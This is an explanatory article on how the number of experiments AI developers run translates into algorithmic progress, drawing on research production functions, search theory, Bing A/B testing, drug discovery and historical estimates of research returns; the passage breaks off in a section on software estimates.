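# Returns to experiment volume in AI algorithmic progress

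## What experiments produce and what "returns" means

Companies that build large AI models improve them by using more computing power (compute) and by finding methods that get more out of each unit of it. They search for better methods by running experiments, which are training or evaluation runs meant to show whether a change to a model, its data or its training method helps. AI companies report that they run more experiments than they used to. Whether their methods improve faster as a result depends on the returns to those experiments, and "returns" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

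Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting text. The rule that sets each adjustment is called the optimizer. In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher suspects that a different optimizer would reach the same quality in fewer steps, so she trains two small models that differ only in their optimizer and compares their prediction errors. The new optimizer matches the old one's final error with 10% less compute. That could be luck, so she repeats the comparison with different random starting values. She may also have tuned the new optimizer more carefully than the old one, so she retunes both. Then she tests models that take ten and a hundred times as much compute to train. If the saving persists, her company trains its next large model with the new optimizer, but if it disappears as the models grow,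 she drops the idea. Each of these training runs is an experiment, including those that lead her to drop the idea.

An adopted optimizer is a small piece of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. A stands for the level that methods have reached. When A doubles, the same result takes half as much compute. The optimizer in the example would raise A by about 11%, since 1 divided by 0.9 is 1.11. Real models combine many such changes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 that went into the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3.

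Experiment volume is the number of experiments a developer completes in a given period. Experiment compute is the computing power used for those experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. One can change without the other. For example, a team that learns to experiment on test models that need half as much compute can double its volume with the same total compute.

### How much compute goes to experiments

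Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate the share used for experiments by subtraction. The most detailed attempt is for OpenAI in 2024, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It relied on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the research bill for 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion of compute for research and development (R&D).

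Epoch AI then separately estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it used the likely size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price of the chips. For the others, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The remaining $4.5 billion or so, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, went neither to serving users nor to the final training of a released model.

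The experiments' share is at most two-thirds because, as Denain and Wu point out, the same money also pays for generating synthetic training data and for training models that are never released. The investor figures also included projections for the last quarter of 2024. But final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish that spending when they went public in January 2026. The estimates were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide error bars on both. All these percentages measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so their share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

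Since 2024, the share of OpenAI's compute that serves users has grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, as they had earlier, experiments could have used at most a little under half of the total, a smaller share than before. The absolute amount still rose, since Epoch AI reported projected R&D compute spending of about $9 billion for 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which gives R&D a 60% share. Epoch AI drew these figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to the company's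 filing for a stock market listing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

### A formula for the rate of progress

To ask what this spending yields, economists use a research production function, a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of progress. The version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995. With compute and labour written out as separate inputs, it reads:

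growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β), where R = F(K, L)

The left side is the speed of progress, the percentage by which methods improve per year. K is experiment compute. L is research labour, the work of thinking up ideas, writing the code to test them and interpreting the results, whether people or AI systems do it. F combines compute and labour into a single quantity, research effort (R). The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace and depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly the current speed responds to effort, and β (beta) determines how much the speed drops as methods get better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same relation with φ, which equals 1 − β, so a φ below 1 in their notation is a β above 0 here.

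The number of experiments enters the formula only through K, and how many experiments a given K represents depends on how large each one is.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

Someone who claims that extra experiments have diminishing returns could have any of three things in mind, and each has its own symbol.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in the current rate of progress from a 1% rise in research effort. If a company doubles its researchers and their compute, its rate of progress doubles if λ is 1, but rises by a factor of only 1.41, the square root of 2, if λ is 0.5. The usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1 is that simultaneous work overlaps. For example, two teams may unknowingly test the same idea, or a team may start an experiment on Monday that a result due on Tuesday would have shown to be pointless.

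If the company keeps its effort constant for years, the difficulty exponent, β, determines whether that effort yields less each year. When β = 0, constant effort gives the same percentage improvement every year. When β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, perhaps because researchers picked the easy ones first, and each doubling of A divides the speed by 2^β. This slowdown is separate from crowding and would happen even if the company coordinated its teams perfectly, with λ at 1.

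Finally, suppose the company doubles its compute and hires nobody. A bare experiment count comes closest to describing this case, where the crucial number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the intuition for why the inputs need each other: researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useless unless researchers come up with experiments worth running. Still, researchers can partly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu note that researchers who choose and design their experiments more carefully can get by with fewer of them.

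Whitfill and Wu use a standard form for F that keeps σ constant:

R = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the expression becomes the product R = K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements and the scarcer one limits output, and when σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The table shows how research effort changes when compute grows and labour does not, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1.

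| σ | Effort after compute doubles | Effort after compute grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

For a single doubling, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2. For a hundredfold increase it matters enormously: at 0.5, no amount of compute can ever do more than double the effort of a fixed research staff. Small changes in compute therefore say little about σ, while forecasts about very large changes depend on it heavily. (Attempts to estimate it have landed on both sides of 1.)

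The exponent λ then applies to the output of F. With σ = 1, equal weights and λ = 0.5, doubling compute alone raises effort by 41% but the speed of progress by only 19%. Tadepalli uses a version with higher returns, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In that version, doubling compute alone speeds progress up by 37%.

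Raw compute may also be the wrong input to measure. If ideas have to be tested at a scale close to that of the largest current models, then the number of these near-frontier experiments a company can run limits research, and each one takes more compute as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu build a second version of their model on this assumption. In it, a developer that quadruples both its experiment compute and the compute used for its largest training run can run exactly as many near-frontier experiments as before. Its total number of experiments could still rise sharply if the additional ones were small.

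### Why steady progress needs growing effort

The following example shows how λ and β interact. Suppose both are 0.5, a value chosen for convenience, and A starts at 1, growing at a rate that would double it every twelve months if sustained. The company then doubles its research effort, both compute and labour, and keeps it at that level.

Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 1.41. But as A rises, the term A^(−0.5) falls, and by the time A reaches 2, it has divided the speed by 1.41, returning it to its old level. Reaching A = 2 takes about ten months, instead of the fourteen it would have taken with the old effort. Progress then continues to slow, even though the company is still working with twice its original effort. The next doubling of A takes fourteen months, and the one after that takes twenty.

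The extra effort permanently raises the level of the company's methods, A, though it speeds up progress only temporarily. After ten years A is about 1.75 times as high as it would have been without the extra effort, and in the very long run it is twice as high. The returns to research, r, are the long-run percentage gain in A from a 1% rise in research effort, and they equal λ divided by β. In the example r is 1, so permanently doubling effort eventually doubles A.

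Much of the interest in r comes from a scenario in which AI systems do the research themselves. Better methods then yield more AI labour from the same chips, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the formula makes the speed of progress proportional to A^(λ−β), which grows with A when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Estimates of r for various kinds of software fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI warns that this calculation treats thinking as the only input. If progress also needs experiments, and better software does not make them much cheaper, an r above 1 does not guarantee acceleration.

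Without such a feedback loop, the company in the example can maintain its speed only by continually adding effort. If r is 1, each doubling of A requires doubling the effort, so ten doublings require about a thousand times the original effort. Barnett found that among pretraining innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute requirement doubled each year. Ideas getting harder could explain this trend, but so could developers with ever larger clusters simply using more compute to test each idea.

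In general, progress accelerates when λ times the growth rate of effort exceeds β times the growth rate of A. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending, for all purposes, has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. For a developer whose research effort also quadruples every year, with λ and β still at 0.5, progress is speeding up if A has been growing threefold a year, holding steady if fourfold, and slowing down if fivefold. The number of experiments could grow equally fast in all three cases, so its growth alone doesn't show whether progress is accelerating.

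## What search theory predicts, and two fields that tested it

Ten times as many experiments can bring ten times the progress or barely more than before, depending on how a developer uses the results. Search theory, which economists built on the mathematics of extreme values, explains why. It treats each idea a researcher could test as having a fixed quality, such as the percentage of training compute it would save. Researchers can't see an idea's quality in advance, but they may have a rough sense of the distribution, in which most ideas do nothing or make things worse, some help slightly, and a few help a great deal. Running an experiment means drawing one idea at random from this distribution and observing its quality.

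### The best of n draws

Suppose every experiment reveals an idea's quality exactly, and the developer can use only one of the ideas it tests. The developer runs n experiments and keeps the best result, roughly as a team does when choosing an optimizer.

Among n independent draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1 in n, whatever the shape of the distribution. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Jones, the economist behind the research production function, compares this to the chance that today's temperature is the highest in a long series of days. Counting the first draw as a record, the expected number of records in n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That comes to 2.9 for ten draws and 7.5 for a thousand, so on average the first ten experiments produce about three records and the next 990 produce fewer than five more.

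The shape of the distribution determines how much each record improves on the last, and only the upper end, or tail, matters for this. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), improvements get smaller as well as rarer. A draw that beats a record of 1 standard deviation above the mean does so by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but the average margin falls to 0.28 when the record is 3 standard deviations above the mean. With an exponential tail, the average improvement is the same however high the old record was. With a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller tail exponent α means a fatter tail, where huge values are less rare. At α = 2, a draw that beats the old record is on average twice as high as that record.

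The table gives the expected best of n draws for each shape.

| Experiments | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Power law with α = 2 (multiples of the smallest value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |

For large n, the normal column grows like the square root of ln n, the exponential column like ln n, and the power-law column like n^(1/α). The columns use different units, so the useful comparison is within each column. Going from 10 experiments to 1,000 multiplies the expected best result by 2.1 if quality is normally distributed, by 2.6 if it is exponentially distributed, and by 9.9 under this power law.

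If the compute savings of candidate optimizers were normally distributed with a mean of 0% and a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 10 would save about 3.1%, the best of 100 about 5.0% and the best of 1,000 about 6.5%. The last 900 experiments would add about 1.5 percentage points.

If the team repeats this contest every month with fresh ideas and the newly improved baseline, its monthly progress equals the expected best draw. Between 100 and 1,000 experiments a month, running 1% more experiments speeds up progress by about 0.11% in the normal case, 0.16% in the exponential case and 0.5% in the power-law case. These percentages correspond to λ, the parallelisation exponent. They are well below 1, even though no two experiments overlap, because the team uses only the best idea each month.

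### Keeping one winner or stacking many

Most improvements to a model don't compete for a single place. A developer can adopt a better optimizer together with cleaner data and a cheaper way of computing attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to one another. If the gains add up, it should adopt every idea that helps, and the total becomes

expected total gain = n · (average of quality, counting harmful ideas as zero)

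For normal quality with a mean of zero, each experiment contributes 0.40 standard deviations on average. With the 2% standard deviation from before, 100 experiments would yield savings that sum to about 80 percentage points, compared with 5 for the single best idea. Doubling the number of experiments would double the total, so stacking has constant returns whatever the shape of the tail, as long as the developer doesn't run out of equally good ideas.

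Real training methods fall somewhere in between. The 36 pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued are a stack, but many of them occupy a place that only one method can fill. Suppose a training recipe has ten such places, and a developer runs 100 experiments on each and keeps the best. The expected total gain is 25 standard deviations, ten times the expected gain from the best of 100 experiments. The developer could then multiply the number of experiments by ten in two ways. Running 1,000 experiments on each of the same ten places raises the total to 32, an increase of 29%. Finding another 90 places worth improving and running 100 experiments on each raises the total tenfold, to 251.

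Two things end the linear phase. Developers may run out of ideas, and if they try the most promising ones first, returns shrink well before that point. The gains from different ideas may also overlap. An optimizer and a new schedule for adjusting its step size might each save 10% when tested alone but only 12% together, because both fix the same instability. The more ideas a developer has already adopted, the more likely a new one is to duplicate the effect of an earlier one.

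### When more draws give steady growth

Economists have used the same mathematics to model a whole economy. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why research employment in the United States had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. In Jones's simplified version, the economy uses the best technique found so far, so a new technique has to beat every earlier one as well as the others found that year.

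With a power-law tail, the best technique grows as n^(1/α), where n now counts all draws to date. If n grows by 6% a year and α is 3, technology improves by 2% a year indefinitely. The chance that any one draw sets a record keeps falling, but researchers make more draws each year, and each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average. With an exponential tail, the same 6% growth in draws adds a constant absolute amount each year, so the growth rate falls towards zero. A steady growth rate in Kortum's model therefore depends on the power law.

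The result fits directly into the research production function. If A = n^(1/α), then n = A^α, and

growth rate of A = (1/α) · (new draws per year) / n = (1/α) · (new draws per year) · A^(−α)

If research effort is measured in draws, λ is 1, the difficulty exponent β equals the tail exponent α, and the returns to research r equal 1/α. Ideas get harder to find in this model because the standard a new idea has to beat keeps rising, while the distribution of ideas stays the same. r exceeds 1 only if α is below 1, and a power law with a tail that fat has no finite average.

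Martin Weitzman, another economist, proposed a theory of recombinant growth in 1998 in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. A recipe that can include or leave out each of 20 techniques has about a million versions, and with 30 techniques it has more than a billion, so ideas to try can hardly run out. As Jones summarises Weitzman's conclusion, the limit on growth is the capacity to process those ideas.

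Jones combined the two approaches. He let the number of ingredients grow exponentially and assumed that researchers learn the quality of every possible combination, so each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. The logarithm of the number of draws then grows exponentially, and steady growth is possible even if the distribution of quality has a thin tail. The next table shows how growth depends on both the speed of sampling and the thickness of the tail. A variable has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed, and a Gompertz distribution has an even thinner tail than the normal.

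| Distribution of quality | Best of n draws grows like | Draws grow exponentially | Draws double with each new ingredient, and ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | n^(1/α) | Steady growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | exp(√ln n) | Growth fades | Growth speeds up |
| Exponential | ln n | Growth fades | Steady growth |
| Normal | √ln n | Growth fades | Steady growth, at half the exponential rate |
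| Gompertz | ln ln n | Growth fades | Growth fades |

The outcome depends on the tail, the number of draws, and the scale used to measure quality. If improvements follow an exponential distribution on a logarithmic scale, the level A follows a power law, so the same set of ideas can look thin-tailed or fat-tailed depending on the scale.

The two models imply different flows of successful ideas, which economists can count using patents. In Kortum's model, successful ideas are large, and a constant flow of them sustains steady growth. Jones's model needs the flow to rise exponentially, because the typical success is only slightly better than what came before. Kortum's model fitted the patent record up to the 1980s. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1985, roughly as many as in 1915 and 1950. By 2019 the number had reached 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Changes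 in patent law could explain some of that increase, so Jones also looked at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes took effect, and found that patenting grew in 121 of them. He interprets this as support for thin tails and small ideas, but acknowledges that nobody has a solid measure of innovation.

Jones raises the objection that people may not be able to evaluate all those combinations. His main answer is that they reject most bad ones without effort, such as chicken ice cream (an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof). This answer works less well for AI developers. Researchers may dismiss silly combinations at a glance, but when they can't predict how two plausible changes to a training method will interact, they have to train a model to find out. The number of draws can then grow no faster than the number of experiments the developer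 can afford, which is the case where growth fades unless the tail is a power law. Jones also assumes that draws are independent and leaves the correlated case to others. But draws that share most of their ingredients tend to have similar quality, so a thousand variants of one recipe provide fewer than a thousand independent chances of a breakthrough.

### Imperfect tests

All of this assumed that an experiment reveals an idea's true quality. In practice, luck and the small size of test models make the result less accurate. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between an idea's test score and its true value. The test ranks ideas perfectly at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.

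If scores and true values are jointly normal and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an idea that scores y has an expected true value of ρ · y. The top score among n ideas is on average the expected best of n draws, so

expected true gain = ρ · (expected best of n draws)

One team runs 30 experiments with a good test (ρ = 0.8). Its best score averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected true gain of 1.63. Another team runs 1,000 experiments with a weaker test (ρ = 0.5). Its best score averages 3.24, which gives a true gain of 1.62. The second team has run 33 times as many experiments for about the same gain. If the first team increases to 100 experiments, the second needs about 20,000 to match it.

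The formula also shows how much a better test helps. With 100 experiments, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected gain by a fifth. To get the same increase with ρ at 0.5, the team would have to run about 450 experiments.

Weak tests also overstate the gain of the winning idea. When the score is the true value plus random noise, the winner's measured gain is on average 1/ρ² times its true gain, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. At ρ = 0.5, that is a factor of four. An automated agent that keeps the highest score will report the inflated figure unless someone repeats the test.

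Repeating tests is one way to raise ρ. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 training runs, and a single run has a ρ of 0.5 because of random noise alone. If it tests 1,000 ideas once each, the expected gain is 1.62. If it tests 125 ideas eight times each and averages the results, ρ rises to 0.85 and the expected gain to 2.2. But repetition reduces only random noise. When a change helps small models and hurts large ones, eight small runs measure the benefit to small models more precisely but don't reveal the harm to large ones.

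### Online experiments at Bing

The example of 125 ideas favours careful testing because quality in it is normally distributed. A study of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, found that the distribution of quality had fat tails, and so recommended the opposite. Microsoft improves Bing through A/B tests, in which a random group of users sees a changed version of the site while another group sees the existing one. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2013 the number of such tests at Bing had grown exponentially and more than 200 were running at once.

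Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, asked how a company with a limited number of users should divide them among tests of different ideas. In their model, the company adopts every change it expects to help, and the gains add up, so this is a case of stacking. Each test measures an idea's quality with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of users in the test. A larger test is more accurate but leaves fewer users for other ideas.

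The best way to divide users among tests depends on whether the tail exponent α is above or below 3. Suppose the company adopts only ideas whose measured gain is several times the likely error. A test with u users then reliably detects ideas whose true quality exceeds some constant divided by √u. Under a power law, the total value of the ideas above that bar is proportional to u^((α−1)/2). When α equals 3, the exponent is 1, so doubling a small test doubles its value. When α is below 3, doubling a small test less than doubles its value, because even a rough test detects the few very large successes that account for most of the gains. The company should then spread its users thinly over many ideas. When α is above 3, a very small test is almost worthless because it can't overturn what the company already believed, so a company short of users should concentrate them on a few promising ideas.

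To find out which case applied, Azevedo and colleagues took 1,466 Bing experiments and removed those with signs of technical faults or missing data. The average test had about 19 million users and lasted eleven days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes had almost no effect. The average measured effect was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%. But the largest was 1.5%, and practitioners value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

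They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution with adjustable tails (Student's t) to the true effects, after allowing for measurement error. The estimated tail exponent for the success rate was 1.15, far below 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) used a slightly higher exponent, 1.31, in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, and also cited evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. A later version of the Bing study, quoted in the marketing newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

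With a tail like that, the average Bing test was much larger than it needed to be. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would have raised Bing's total gain by 18.5% (17% in the later version). The 18.5% figure implies that a 1% increase in the number of experiments raises the total gain by about 0.93%, which is close to constant returns. The journal version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), still recommends testing more ideas, possibly with a smaller sample for each.

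Those figures come from a calculation, not from Bing actually running 20% more tests. The calculation assumes that gains add up and that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones. The second assumption has some support. In one part of Bing, reviewers rejected about 20% of ideas before A/B testing, and their scores predicted test results poorly. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing the extra ideas.

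The three other short-term measures also had fat tails, with exponents between 0.8 and 1.3. But for two measures of long-term user engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the estimates were 3.8 and 4.0, on the other side of the dividing line, where large tests make sense. The case for many small tests is therefore strongest for the measure that is easiest to move, though the long-term estimates may be less reliable because long-term engagement is much harder to move and to measure.

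Fat tails also change how a company should read its results. Under a normal distribution, it should discount every measured gain by the same proportion. Under the distribution fitted to Bing, it should discount small gains heavily because they are mostly luck, while a very large gain is probably real. The threshold for adopting a change depends on the cost of adoption. If adoption costs nothing, Azevedo and colleagues find that Bing should adopt any change whose measured gain is at least 0.47 standard errors, a result most scientists would dismiss as noise. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. AI developers also face adoption costs when a change complicates the training code, since engineers have to maintain it and test later ideas against it.

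AI research resembles Bing in that developers make many changes to a mature system, most of which do little, and can adopt many at once. The important difference is that shrinking a training run changes what is being tested, because the model itself gets smaller. Showing a new search page to 1 million people instead of 20 million only makes the result noisier, since they are still real users of the real product. The 75% figure therefore can't simply be applied to a developer that replaces one large run with twenty small ones. It applies better to a choice between repeating a run and testing another idea at the same scale, provided that the savings from AI research ideas are also fat-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating even to newer software products and advise people in other fields to measure how fat their own tails are.

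### Drug discovery

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies became far better at testing large numbers of candidates, yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years, an almost hundredfold rise. This trend is known as Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards). *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes both the technical gains and the rising cost. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by a factor of perhaps 800. After the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein by a factor of ten. Yet candidates were more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s.

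Scannell and Bosley explain the contrast with a model close to the formula for imperfect tests. Each candidate has a score in a screening test, such as how strongly it binds to a protein, and a true value, such as whether it works in patients. The two are jointly normal, and their correlation, which Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity, is the ρ of the formula. A company takes forward only the candidates that score above a threshold, and screening more of them lets it raise the threshold, for example from the top hundredth to the top thousandth. Scannell and Bosley measure success by the share of selected candidates that are good enough to become drugs.

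Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even several orders of magnitude more screening hardly helped. Volume made a large difference only when the test was already good, especially if suitable candidates were very rare. The effect of ρ is stronger here than in the formula for the expected gain, where the gain rises in proportion to ρ, because a drug must exceed a high threshold to count and a weak test seldom finds candidates that good. The proportional formula better fits an AI developer that can use any saving, however small, while the drug model better fits one looking for a rare breakthrough.

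Companies can try to make up for weak tests by using several in a row, and Scannell and Bosley calculated how many candidates that takes. They assumed that a tenth of all candidates are good and that each test would pass the top tenth of the starting set. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 need 70, and they still let through a larger share of bad candidates. An additional test can make selection worse if its results correlate closely with an earlier test's but only weakly with success in patients. Agreement between two screening tests is therefore poor evidence that either works. The same caution applies to an AI researcher who finds that an idea improves several similar benchmarks on a small model.

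Scannell and Bosley suspect that predictive validity fell, even as technology improved, because the best tests fell out of use once they had succeeded. A laboratory model that predicts patients' responses well leads to effective treatments, after which companies lose interest in that disease. They move on to diseases that have no good model and keep using bad ones because nothing better exists. Managers may have added to the problem, since they can easily count and report the number of compounds screened but can at best make an educated guess about the validity of a new screening method.

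They present this as a hypothesis. They didn't measure the average correlation in 1950 and again in 2010. Their calculations show that a modest decline could have cancelled enormous gains in volume, but other causes could have contributed. As treatments improve, a new drug has more to beat, and in their model a higher bar makes an unchanged test look worse. They are sceptical of the more common explanation that companies had already picked the low-hanging fruit. They argue that people who offer this explanation rarely define which discoveries count as low-hanging, tend to underrate how hard the earlier ones were, and risk circularity if their only evidence that the remaining ones are harder is that research has become less productive. They also point to an increase in drug approvals from about 2012, which they attribute to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple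 genetic causes. That increase fits their explanation better than the low-hanging-fruit one.

Screening is also only the first stage of drug development, and failures in the later, more expensive stages account for most of the total cost. Making screening a thousand times cheaper saves little if the same proportion of candidates still fail in clinical trials. AI developers also test ideas in stages, from small runs through larger ones to the final training run. If the early tests predict later results poorly, additional small experiments mostly add candidates that fail in the later, more expensive runs.

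But AI developers can check how well their early tests predict final outcomes, which drug companies mostly can't. As Scannell and Bosley note, drug companies never directly measure most of the correlations between early tests and final outcomes, and a candidate drug takes years to evaluate. An AI developer can train small and large models with and without the same change and see within weeks or months whether the small runs ranked the ideas correctly. By doing this for many ideas, including ideas that did poorly in the small runs, it can estimate ρ. However, the larger runs reduce the total number of experiments, because they use compute that could have gone to many more small ones.

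## Evidence from the history of research effort

Economists have studied computer chips, crops, whole economies and, more recently, software using comparisons like the one behind Eroom's law. They compare long records of research effort, such as the number of researchers, with long records of results, such as the number of transistors on a chip, to work out how much effort each step of progress took in different periods.

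The research production function turns this comparison into an estimate of r, the returns to research. Since λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A when progress is steady,

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of effort)

The parameter r is the number of times A doubles each time effort doubles. Calculating it requires only two growth rates, but both must have been roughly constant for a long time.

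### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the resulting progress for a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but in 2014 they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do it as in 1971. Progress per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

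Despite the 18-fold fall, the same figures give a high r of about 5. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Each doubling of density needed roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

Returns to research look much lower in other fields. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk magazine, yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. These figures imply an r of about 0.2 to 0.3. Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, as reported in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from Epoch AI (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). At that value, doubling productivity takes almost nine times the research effort.

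These values are hard to compare across fields because r depends on how progress is measured. If engineers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, each doubling of density would count as a 41% increase, and r would drop from about 5 to about 2.6 even though the chips were the same. For AI, A measures savings in compute, so the closest comparisons are with other software whose efficiency researchers measure the same way.

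### Scarcer ideas or something else

Bloom and colleagues infer the growth of ideas from results such as crop yields, which they assume grow in step with ideas. Asterisk gives a hypothetical case where this assumption fails. Researchers keep breeding better seeds, but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate even though the research is as productive as ever.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore measured separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. They used records of all US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, linked to patent grants. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose, as did breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 1% later got about 0.26%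 more patents, and by the 2010s the figure was 0.48%. Firms with faster patent growth also had faster productivity growth, and this link didn't weaken. But the part of growth that patents don't explain fell, especially after 2002. Asterisk's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding innovation, since less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

A Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, supports the same conclusion. It finds that returns to R&D in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and infers that rivals' inventions now make each firm's research obsolete sooner.

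Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter, and their estimates don't establish that the extra spending caused the extra patents. Jones's model of small ideas also predicts a growing number of patents, although the rise in breakthrough patents fits that model less well. Still, the results show that when many steps separate an idea from output, falling output per researcher is weak evidence that ideas are getting scarcer. This objection matters less for software, because a faster chess program counts as progress even if nobody sells it.

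Another objection is that the average researcher may have become less able as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. They infer this partly from the fact that people who leave research for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people who only just chose research are less able than the average researcher. If so, headcount overstates the growth of research effort, and part of the measured decline in research productivity should end when research stops taking a growing share of workers. Allowing for this nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that standard models predict. A similar bias could affect estimates for AI companies, whose staff has been growing far faster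 than the US research workforce ever did.

Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem when they refitted the US data and let λ take any value, instead of setting it to 1 as Bloom and colleagues had. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The best fit gave an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But a model in which research effort had no effect on productivity (λ = 0) fitted nearly as well, and a standard test couldn't reject it (p = 0.13). These data alone therefore don't establish that more research speeds up productivity growth.

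### Estimates for other software

For four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over multiple years and a count of the people publishing on the subject, taken from a database of academic papers. One data point can't determine several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and gave more weight to those that fitted the observed rate.

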